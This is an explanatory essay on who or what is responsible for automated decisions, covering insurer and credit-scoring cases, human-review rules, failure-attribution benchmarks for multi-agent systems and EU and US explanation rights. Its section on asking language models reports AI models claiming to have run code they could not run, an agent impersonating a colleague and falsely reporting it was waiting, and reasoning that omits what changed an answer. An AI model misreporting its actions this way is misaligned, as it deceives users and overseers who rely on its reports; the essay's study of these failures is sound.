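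In March 2025, federal judge Dale Drozd let part of the lawsuit go ahead (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). The patients' health plans required a medical director to judge whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors were the ones using PxDx. Drozd rejected a reading of the plans that would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage a judge considers only whether a claim is plausible, so he made no finding about how carefully the doctors worked.

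Attribution also determined who could sue. Drozd dismissed three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had never evaluated their claims. Other insurers have also denied that an algorithm handled the claims at issue. Patients can find it hard to prove otherwise (Bloomberg Government, *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*), because the insurer holds the log. In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) even denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

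By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and the plaintiffs proposed to ask on 29 October for permission to represent a wider class. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. The plaintiffs' lawyers may therefore have the records that would show what the doctors opened and for how long, but no court has yet considered them.

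### Hidden people behind an automated service

The plaintiffs say that doctors at Cigna signed decisions made by a computer. US prosecutors allege the reverse about nate, a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that its AI could complete a purchase on any retail website. In an April 2025 press release, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says the real automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines allegedly entered the orders by hand. The company also added bots in late 2021, though Saniger had told investors it didn't use them.

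A customer who bought a pair of sneakers could not have told which component handled the order, because the sneakers arrived either way. The indictment alleges that the company did know, and that it tracked automation rates on a dashboard. It also alleges that Saniger, who had raised more than $40 million, restricted access to the dashboard and told employees to keep the rate secret. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025 (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims*, 2025).

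An auditor checking for hidden labour should therefore look beyond the software's own trace to payrolls, contractors' invoices and the times orders went through, which are harder to keep consistent with a false story. Similarly, a model provider's bill can reveal a call that the bank's log left out.

### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

European law has had to define what counts as a human decision because Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. One case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks. A bank refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what her score was based on. SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but refused to reveal the factors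 and their weights, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU was also worried that treating only the lender as the decider would leave a gap in protection, because the agency wouldn't have to explain the score to OQ and the lender generally wouldn't have the information to do so.

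The Court asked how strongly the score influenced lending and did not examine what any bank employee read or thought. The score would still have counted as a decision if staff had studied every low score carefully and agreed with it, because the pattern of refusals would have been the same. Some later summaries overstate what the Court found. Barot writes that employees never contested the score and that the Court found their intervention not to be meaningful, but the Court's reasoning contains no such finding.

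The Court's test in SCHUFA also differs from the but-for test. If the invented bank bought its scores from an agency, the score would probably play a "determining role" in its lending generally, and so in applicant A's case. But correcting A's score alone would not have got her the loan. The Court's test concerns how a component usually influences decisions, so a bank can satisfy or fail it without knowing what changed the outcome for a particular applicant.

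### Uber, Ola and the burden of proof

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and largely granted their requests for information about the algorithms, according to Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. The Ola drivers wanted to know about a fraud probability score, an earnings profile and how the company allocated trips. In one of the Uber cases, the company had closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud, and the court examined whether Uber's risk team had really made that decision.

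Published accounts of that case conflict. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that all the deactivations involved meaningful human intervention, while Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) describes the dismissals as automated. Eurofound's description is closer to the ruling. The court held that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic role. WageIndicator's own summary mentions one gap in the evidence, the lack of examples or figures for drivers whom the risk team had contacted before deciding whether to close an account permanently.

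A company can therefore lose this argument because it lacks records, even if its staff were careful. Eurofound also reports that in October 2023 Uber had to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the April decision, plus €4,000 for each further day.

### What regulators now expect of a reviewer

In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities said that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, and that a token gesture doesn't count. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new UK rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

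The ICO's draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (31 March 2026) explains what "meaningful" requires. The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still change, and have the ability and authority to change it. She should also understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the data behind the result. These requirements apply to every decision about a person. If the loan officer studied one file in twenty and accepted the system's results for the rest without review, the other nineteen decisions would be automated. The ICO also tells organisations to record how the human took part.

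Within the same process, only some people may get a genuine review. For the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the regulator examined employers that used automated recruitment tools. Most believed their managers made the decisions, but the evidence often suggested that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates. In the ICO's illustration, a manager reads the "green" applications, reads some of the "amber" ones, and glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The red rejections are solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. An overall figure for review time or for how often decisions are overturned would hide these differences, so the employer would need to break it down by score.

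The ICO's draft guidance is complicated to apply to systems that mix models with rules. The ICO says that software may not be making a decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule that a person set. In its example, a shop accepts certain payment cards, and the human who chose the cards made the decision. But the ICO also says that designing an automated system doesn't count as meaningful human involvement in its results.

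If the bank removed its loan officer, applicant B's refusal, which came from a credit model, would be an automated decision. Applicant C's refusal came from a fixed bankruptcy rule, so the bank might argue that the person who wrote the rule had made the decision years earlier. A bankruptcy has far more serious consequences than a declined payment card, so the ICO may well reject that argument. For applicant A, the score and the rule were each enough for a refusal, and the draft gives no example of that kind. The legal status of her refusal could then depend on how the bank attributed it. What information the bank would owe each applicant is a separate legal question.

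### Handovers between a driver and a car

Automated cars record who was in charge more exactly than most offices do. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate and allow the driver to stop controlling the car. It requires these cars to have a recorder called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. The recorder logs each time the system switches on or off and how the driver took over, such as by steering or pressing a button. It also logs emergency manoeuvres, serious failures, detected collisions, and each transition demand (the car's request that the driver take control) and the reason for it. Each entry has a date and a time accurate to within a second, and an investigator must be able to tell which software version was running.

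Suppose the log reads as follows:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:03:10 | transition demand |
| 14:03:17 | system off, driver steered |
| 14:03:18 | collision detected |

This establishes who was driving, which would otherwise depend on the driver's account. The system was driving until about 14:03:17, and the driver had control when the car hit something. At the bank, the corresponding entry would show when the officer opened the file, while the recommendation could still be changed.

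The log doesn't show what the driver could see, whether she understood the request, or whether anyone could have avoided the collision in the second that remained. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres in that time. The regulation normally gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins bringing itself to a stop, but this is a design requirement, not a measurement of this driver. A separate crash recorder may add the speed and braking. Liability depends on national law, but a log that records the driver as in control at the moment of impact makes it easy to blame her.

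## Asking a language model which component was responsible

A bank employee facing a long trace and an impatient applicant may ask a language model which component was responsible rather than read the trace herself. She could ask the model that drafted the refusal letter, or give the trace to a different model. These two methods fail for different reasons.

### Asking the system about itself

*Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published in 2025 by the non-profit lab Transluce, reports that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. It told one user that it had run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT", and it tended to defend such claims by inventing more details. Transluce suggested that one possible cause was that the software deleted the model's private reasoning after each turn, so the model could no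 longer read that reasoning when a user asked how it had reached an earlier answer.

Agents also misreport actions that are still on record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company. The agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. If asked what was delaying the job, it would presumably have given Alex as the reason.

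Even a model's report that it has finished its work may be unreliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites results in which one model submitted work in every trial, but an independent check accepted only 44% of it.

Models can also misidentify themselves. In December 2024, Wiggers reported in TechCrunch that DeepSeek V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT, possibly because its training data included ChatGPT's output. ChatGPT, whose policy is to name the active model when asked, could also give the wrong name unless the software supplies it.

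A model's written reasoning may also leave out what changed its answer. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Both models are old, so these rates may not apply to newer ones. But a risk score in a judge's prompt is the same kind of hint, and a judge that follows the score may write a justification that omits it.

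### What the model has in front of it

A language model answers using what it learned in training and its context, the text the software has given it. A router chooses the model before the model receives any text. A filter may block an answer after the model has written it, and a cut-off rule runs in another program. None of these leaves a record in the context unless an engineer has arranged for it.

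At the invented bank, the model that drafts applicant A's letter receives the decline and the policy passages, but not her score or the result of the bankruptcy check. If the officer asks the model which check caused the decline, and the retriever happened to fetch the bankruptcy clause, it will probably answer "the bankruptcy", which is half right, but only by luck.

Suppose the officer pastes in the whole trace, with the score of 0.82, the bankruptcy match and the rule that combines them. The model can now work out that either check alone was enough. But it is reading a record that any other model could read equally well, so its answer is no longer a self-report. Being part of the pipeline gives it no extra information about the other parts, and it still can't report anything the trace omits.

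A model won't necessarily use the evidence in front of it. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Asking a model about a failure at least directs its attention to the failure, which no one did for the agents in those runs.

### A benchmark for reading the log

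In automated failure attribution, a language model reads the log of a failed run and tries to identify which agent was responsible, and at which step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It has 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions, mostly by searching the web and running code. Software assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question, and each of these contributed one log of at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

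Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs to identify the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled the doubtful ones by discussion.

This is a but-for test with a tie-breaking rule, which matters when two errors stand in the way of the loan. Suppose both of applicant A's checks were wrong, because the score came from a stranger's file and the bankruptcy was her brother's. Applying Zhang and colleagues' definition means correcting one step, leaving earlier steps unchanged, and correcting any later errors. If the credit model ran first, correcting it would get A the loan, but correcting only the bankruptcy rule would not, since the wrong score would remain. The credit model would be the decisive error. If the bank ran the checks in the opposite order,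 the bankruptcy rule would be the decisive error.

Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same benchmark but word the definition differently, letting the later steps run on their own after the correction. The rule would then still find the brother's bankruptcy, and A's refusal would have no decisive error.

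Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of asking GPT-4o to find the mistake in a log. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% in identifying the decisive step.

The 53.5% and 14.2% figures come from different methods. Reading the whole log gave 53.5% accuracy for the agent and about 9% for the step, while reading one step at a time gave 32% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Each figure is an average over four settings, two of which supplied the correct answer to the original question, which an investigator often doesn't have. Choosing a step at random would have scored about 12% on the same average, only slightly below the 14.2%.

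### Whether later scores are comparable

Scores have risen a great deal since. Liao and colleagues trace how an error passes from step to step, pick out a few suspect steps, and ask the model whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, do something similar with a graph showing which earlier steps each step used. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, ask newer models the question directly.

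Some papers use a larger collection, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's makers planted an error in a successful run and kept the run only if the error made it fail. The labels therefore come from a test rather than an expert's opinion. In *RecordRoute* (2026), Duan, Li and colleagues trained a simple ranking program on these runs that compares the words and letter sequences in each step without using a language model.

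| Work and reader | Failed runs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | short and long, four settings averaged | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 126 short | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 58 long | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra | some of the short ones | 65.1% | 52.4% |
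| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | some of the long ones | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | 300 with planted errors | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues, ranking program | 6,257 with planted errors | – | 90.9% |
| Duan and colleagues, ranking program | 218 natural failures from another benchmark | – | 27.1% |

Liao and colleagues' result is the fairest comparison with the original 2025 paper, because they used GPT-4o on the same logs and withheld the correct answers. In that setting, step scores really did improve, from the original paper's best of 16.6% to 50.0% on the short logs and from 8.8% to 32.8% on the long ones.

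It's harder to say which method is now best. Pooled over all 184 logs, Liao and colleagues' results are about 69% for the agent and 45% for the step. Deng and colleagues' figures are higher, but the two teams used different models. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. With 28 runs, a score of 39% could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 24% to 58%.

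The results on planted errors belong in a separate category. The accuracy of Duan and colleagues' program fell from 90.9% on planted errors to 27.1% on natural failures, even though they retrained it on natural failures. Planted errors may have a recognisable style. The runs with natural failures also had about 27 steps to choose from, compared with about 6 in the runs with planted errors, and there were far fewer examples to learn from. A supplier that advertises 90% accuracy should therefore say whether the errors were planted or natural.

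Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models hold more information than their answers show. Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14% of short runs, but a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity found it in 48%. The classifier learned from labelled examples, so it may have partly learned the labellers' habits.

The task is hard partly because, according to *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a graph of which agent used whose output doesn't show whether the agent used it correctly. In the paper's example, a program correctly worked out that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error carried through to the final answer. When the researchers gave the reading model only such a graph, the results were mixed. Adding a check of whether each agent had used its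 source correctly raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

### Components that are not on the list of suspects

The benchmark accepts only an agent as the cause of a failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues searched the raw Magentic-One logs and found that 26 of the 58 runs had ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. The block crashed the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

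In at least 21 of these runs, human annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator. Their label may still be right about an earlier mistake, since a run can go wrong long before a filter ends it. But a model with a perfect score on the benchmark would give the wrong answer if asked which component produced the final answer, because the surrounding software produced it after a filter had stopped the agents.

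Failure attribution also assumes that something failed. Nothing went wrong in applicant C's case if the bankruptcy was real and the bank's rule was lawful. A model told to find the mistake in C's trace might well report one anyway. Chaughule and colleagues contrast failure attribution with their own audit, which attributed correct decisions as well as wrong ones.

### Asking a narrower question

Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, drop the assumption that the agent failed and let the auditor specify what needs explaining. In their example, an airline's agent cancels a reservation. If the auditor asks which policy allowed the cancellation, the answer is a rule near the start of the record, but if she asks where the reservation number came from, the answer is the customer's message. Asking only which step was responsible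 would not have separated these two questions.

Their method, published in September 2026, works without access to the model that acted:

1. The software writes an alternative to the action that leaves out the part in question, such as cancelling without that particular reservation number.
2. A small open model reads the history and both versions, and the software measures how strongly it prefers the real one.
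3. The software calculates how sensitive that preference is to each token in the history. Call this *a<sub>i</sub>* for token *i*.
4. It multiplies *a<sub>i</sub>* by exp(*R<sub>i</sub>*/*τ*), where *R<sub>i</sub>* is the token's similarity to the auditor's question and *τ* controls how much the similarity counts.
5. It adds up the results for each step, divides by the square root of the number of tokens so that long steps don't win on length alone, and ranks the steps.
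6. Three small models each produce a ranking. If they disagree about the top step, a language model chooses among their leading candidates.

When *τ* is 0.1, a token with similarity 0.3 counts about seven times as much as an equally sensitive token with similarity 0.1.

Liu and colleagues wrote 1,396 questions about simulated customer-service and office tasks and used 1,041 of them for the main test. The method found the right source for 64.5% of those questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best commercial model they tried. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already older than the models in Zheng and colleagues' study. The method and Claude each recovered the exact chain of steps between source and action for only about 30% of questions.

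The ranking depends on the question. When the researchers asked instead about a different aspect of the same action, the original source dropped well down the list.

The bank could use this method to ask which earlier step supplied the "twelve months" in C's letter. It would probably point to the policy search. That would not prove that the letter depended on the search, because the method measures the sensitivity of the small models that read the history, not of the model that wrote the letter. Liu and colleagues say that their results describe the visible record, not causes inside the acting model, and should support human judgement in consequential cases.

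### Triage and verdict

How accurate the model's answer must be depends on how it will be used. Jarmak separates triage, which ranks cases or steps for someone to investigate, from a verdict, which names the responsible action with enough evidence for another reviewer to dispute it. A wrong suggestion in triage wastes some of the investigator's time, but a wrong verdict can lead an engineer to repair a part that worked, or a bank to blame a supplier that did nothing wrong.

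The simplest prompt, which gives the model the whole log at once, may be enough for triage. In Deng and colleagues' tests with GLM-5.2, it found the exact step only 17.9% of the time, against 52.7% for their own method, but it came within three steps 68.5% of the time, against 71.7%. With another model, the simple prompt was slightly ahead. Most of these logs have ten steps or fewer, though, so "within three steps" can cover most of a log, which makes both methods look more accurate than they are.

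Totals over many cases can be more useful than single answers. On the long logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' original methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, even though they were wrong about many individual runs. A bank could reasonably use such totals to decide which component to examine first, but not to tell applicant B what happened in her case.

Jarmak wants a verdict to record the first action that went wrong, what it changed, which later component relied on the change, and the supporting evidence. It should also give the alternatives considered and the reviewer's name and confidence. The reviewer also has to know what each component was supposed to check. If a public register listed a bankruptcy that had already ended, the bank's rule would have worked correctly on bad data. The register would be responsible, unless the bank had given the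 rule or the officer the job of checking dates. No model, however capable, can determine responsibility from a trace that doesn't record those duties.

### Duration, length and the last action

Triage with monitoring tools takes even less effort, because they display or rank steps by features that can be measured without reading the steps. Mahale designed an experiment to test whether three of these features indicate which steps were causes: how long a step took, how many tokens it produced, and whether it took the final action. Each comes from a documented practice in an existing tool. Mahale dropped a fourth feature, how recent a step was, after finding no tool that ranked steps that way.

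The bankruptcy rule alone refused Applicant C, but it takes only a few milliseconds and returns one word. The language model takes several seconds and writes 400 tokens, and the officer sends the letter. Judging responsibility by duration would therefore wrongly point to the officer or the language model, judging by length would point to the language model, and judging by final action would point to the officer.

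Failed runs provide some evidence about the last feature. *CoLFA* (2026) looked at those where the labelled error was an agent's decision. In one benchmark, 65.3% of those errors came from an agent other than the one that gave the final output. In the long Who&When logs, the share was 36.8%.

Mahale plans to rank the steps of real decisions by their effect, measured through reruns with shared random numbers, and compare this ranking with the one each feature gives. Mahale mainly predicts that the features' rankings will still favour recent and wordy steps after allowing for the steps' true effects. Mahale also expects that in some decisions the features will rank the step with the largest effect near the bottom. Mahale would leave out decisions that don't replay reliably and report how many there were.

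Mahale published the plan for the experiment in September 2026 but did not run it, because it needed a live regulated pipeline and none was available. Until someone runs it, a bank has no measured basis for treating the longest or wordiest step in a trace as the one that made the decision.

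## What the law requires people to be told

A refused applicant can ask for an explanation even though there is no settled way to measure a component's effect. What the bank must tell applicant A depends on where she lives. In the EU, she could ask about the role of an AI system or the logic of an automated decision. In the United States, the bank would have to give reasons from the part of its process that she failed. None of these laws requires the bank to provide a trace or calculate shares of responsibility.

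### The right to an explanation in the EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness. *Article 86*, a page from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets out a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a listed system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she believes it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

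The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Mahale points out that if the bank bought its credit model, the company that built the model owes A nothing under this article, although that company knows the most about how the model works. Mahale also reads the two parts of the right as not covering how the system produced its output. On that reading, A could learn that a model scored her and what the bank did with the score, but not which of her debts raised the score.

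A truthful answer would tell A that the credit model gave her 0.82 and that the bank declines anyone at 0.70 or above. It would also tell her that a separate rule found an open bankruptcy, that either result was enough for a refusal, and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal. Both checks look like "main elements" of the decision. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An answer that named only the score would not meet that standard, because A could successfully challenge the score and still be refused over the bankruptcy.

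The bank might use the but-for test as a defence, arguing that it didn't refuse A "on the basis of" the model's output because it would have refused her anyway over the bankruptcy. Article 86 doesn't mention that test, and in the SCHUFA case the Court of Justice looked at how strongly lenders generally rely on a score. A court that took the same approach here would probably reject the argument.

Applicant C's position is less clear, because her score was fine and only the bankruptcy rule stopped her. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to generate its outputs (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act). A fixed rule about bankruptcies doesn't infer anything. If the credit model alone is the AI system, C's refusal didn't rest on its output and she has no claim. She may have one if the whole pipeline is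 a single AI system, which is the view Mahale prefers for pipelines built around a language model. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, complex and agentic systems are also assessed as a whole, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. But that passage concerns several AI systems working together, and a rule may not count as an AI system.

The loan officer's involvement matters less under the AI Act than under data-protection law. Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines treat human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so the bank couldn't take its credit model out of the high-risk class by having an officer check the results.

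Article 86 doesn't entitle A to know that a language model wrote her letter, because the letter came after the decision. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, but that won't help someone who gets her refusal on paper. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

### Whether anyone can use Article 86 yet

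Mahale argues that the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026, but that the duty to keep the supporting records does not apply until 2 December 2027. If so, for sixteen months people have a right to an explanation, but nobody has to keep the records needed to give one.

The dates are correct. The Act's general start date is 2 August 2026, and the exceptions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* don't include the chapter that contains Article 86. In July 2026 an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed most of the rest:

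| Article | What it does | Applies to credit scoring from |
|---|---|---|
| 86 | deployer explains a decision on request | 2 August 2026 |
| 6 | settles which systems are high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| 12 | system must be able to log events | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 | provider keeps the logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 21 | provider gives the authorities access to the logs | 2 December 2027 |
| 26 | deployer keeps logs, and tells people that it is using a high-risk system on them | 2 December 2027 |

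Until the duty in the last row applies, the Act doesn't require the bank to tell A about the credit model unprompted, so she may not know to ask about it.

The delay occurred because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to the recitals (the explanatory preamble) of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). That is a good reason to postpone certification, but a weak one to postpone telling A why she didn't get a loan, because that explanation needs no technical standard.

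But the second row of the table is a problem for Mahale's claim. Article 86 covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6 is the rule that makes those systems high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the classification rules are among those postponed. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then.

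A's lawyer would answer that Article 86 refers to the list itself, which includes credit scoring. The legislators also chose which chapters to postpone, and this was not one of them. I expect a court would take that answer seriously, because under the bank's argument the article would be in force but have no effect.

The bank has a better argument in Article 111(2), which exempts older systems. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, if a high-risk system was put into service before the new rules on such systems apply, the Act binds its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. "Operator" includes deployers, and the exemption is from "this Regulation", which on its face includes Article 86.

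For credit scoring, the cut-off is 2 December 2027. Every credit model in use today went into service before then, and changes made before then don't bring a model under the Act. Read literally, Article 111(2) therefore exempts the bank for all of Mahale's sixteen months. The original Act set the cut-off at 2 August 2026, so a system launched after that date would have come under Article 86 from its first day. The Omnibus seems to have delayed the right to an explanation, without amending it, by moving the cut-off.

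The exemption could also last well beyond 2027. According to the recitals, it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. If a supplier sold its credit model to one bank in 2025, another bank could install the same design in 2029 and still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age, but private banks have no such deadline. Replacing the bankruptcy rule with a language model would probably be a significant change, while moving the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.72 probably wouldn't be.

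The exemption can also be read more narrowly, as covering only the high-risk obligations, which would leave A's right intact. The recitals discuss it in terms of providers, certification and placing products on the market, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes it as covering "the high-risk obligations". But recitals guide interpretation and can't override an article, so the literal wording favours the bank, though not by enough to settle the point. Mahale's claim is right about the dates, but it is doubtful whether A could enforce the right today.

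She may already believe that she can, because Austria's social-affairs ministry told consumers in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. The manual predates the Omnibus. She may also have trouble finding someone to complain to. When the Future of Privacy Forum updated its timeline, several member states had not yet appointed authorities, and only a handful had notified the Commission of a contact point.

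### What the logs will have to contain

From December 2027, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists three purposes for the logs: identifying situations where the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. All three concern the system as a whole, so a log could serve them well without showing which check stopped A.

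The Act sets minimum contents for the logs of only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The last item is what A would want to know about her loan officer. The Act sets no minimum for credit scoring, so the provider chooses the level of detail.

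Providers and deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control. If a supplier's server ran the credit model, the bank might hold only part of A's trace. Mahale compares this period with the ten years for which providers keep technical documentation. The general description of a system can therefore outlast the record of any one case by years. Financial institutions instead keep their logs under the rules for financial records.

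The Act leaves the contents of a log to a technical standard, which could fill in the missing detail. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted one on logging, prEN 18229-1, and a public enquiry on it closed on 20 August 2026. Mahale hadn't been able to read the draft by September. In the Commission's request for the standard, the specification for logging is only 32 words long and requires the drafters to cover everything in Article 12 of the Act.

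A company that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply, but only once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Mahale found no such reference for any standard under the Act. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027.

Even a detailed log of the software might leave out the officer's role. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, timestamps and model versions isn't enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do what. At the bank, the log might show that the officer confirmed A's refusal, but not whether anyone had told her to check the bankruptcy.

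### Access to the logic of a decision under the GDPR

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, published a commentary arguing that Article 86 is therefore secondary to the GDPR. This helps A, because the GDPR has applied since 2018.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask an organisation what it does with her data. If it makes the kind of automated decisions about her that Article 22 restricts, she is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The organisation normally has a month to reply.

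The Court of Justice explained what that means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't understand either. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

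That suggestion is close to a but-for test, and it has the usual problem in A's case. A bank that varied one fact at a time could truthfully tell her that neither lower debts alone nor the end of her bankruptcy alone would have changed the decision. She needs to know that both together would have. The Court didn't consider such a case, but an answer that omits the only route to a loan is hard to call meaningful.

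The words "actually applied" also matter. If the bank checks for bankruptcies first and stopped when it found A's, the model never scored her, and a general description of the bank's scoring method would misdescribe her case. The bank has to know which components ran to answer correctly.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company can't refuse access on that ground alone, and that national law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a business secret is involved. The company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right of access and decides how much the person sees. The authority or court may therefore learn the exact cut-off and weights used in A's case while A gets only a summary.

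A's case is weaker if the loan officer really reviewed her file, because the decision then wasn't solely automated and the bank will say it doesn't have to explain the logic. If the score came from an outside agency and the bank relied on it heavily, A may have a claim against the agency under the SCHUFA ruling. Article 86 would be most useful to applicants whose loan officers review files carefully, because it covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output, so its starting date also matters most to those applicants.

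### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law comes closest to requiring disclosure of which component made a decision, and its wording is much older than current systems. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses credit, it must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

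Under the official commentary, when a lender combines credit scoring with human judgement, the reasons for a refusal "must come from the component of the system that the applicant failed". If the score alone led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors that the model scored. If the score fell in a grey area and a person then refused the application, the reasons must come from both components. The Federal Reserve wrote the commentary, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which took over the regulation in 2011, reissued it with this rule and the paragraph on automatic denials mentioned earlier.

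B's letter must therefore give scored factors, such as the size of her debts, and C's must give the bankruptcy. The commentary has no example of someone who fails two parts independently, as A did. But it forbids leaving out any principal reason, so A's letter should give both the bankruptcy and the main factors behind her score. The commentary also suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, which leaves room for the bankruptcy and three scored factors.

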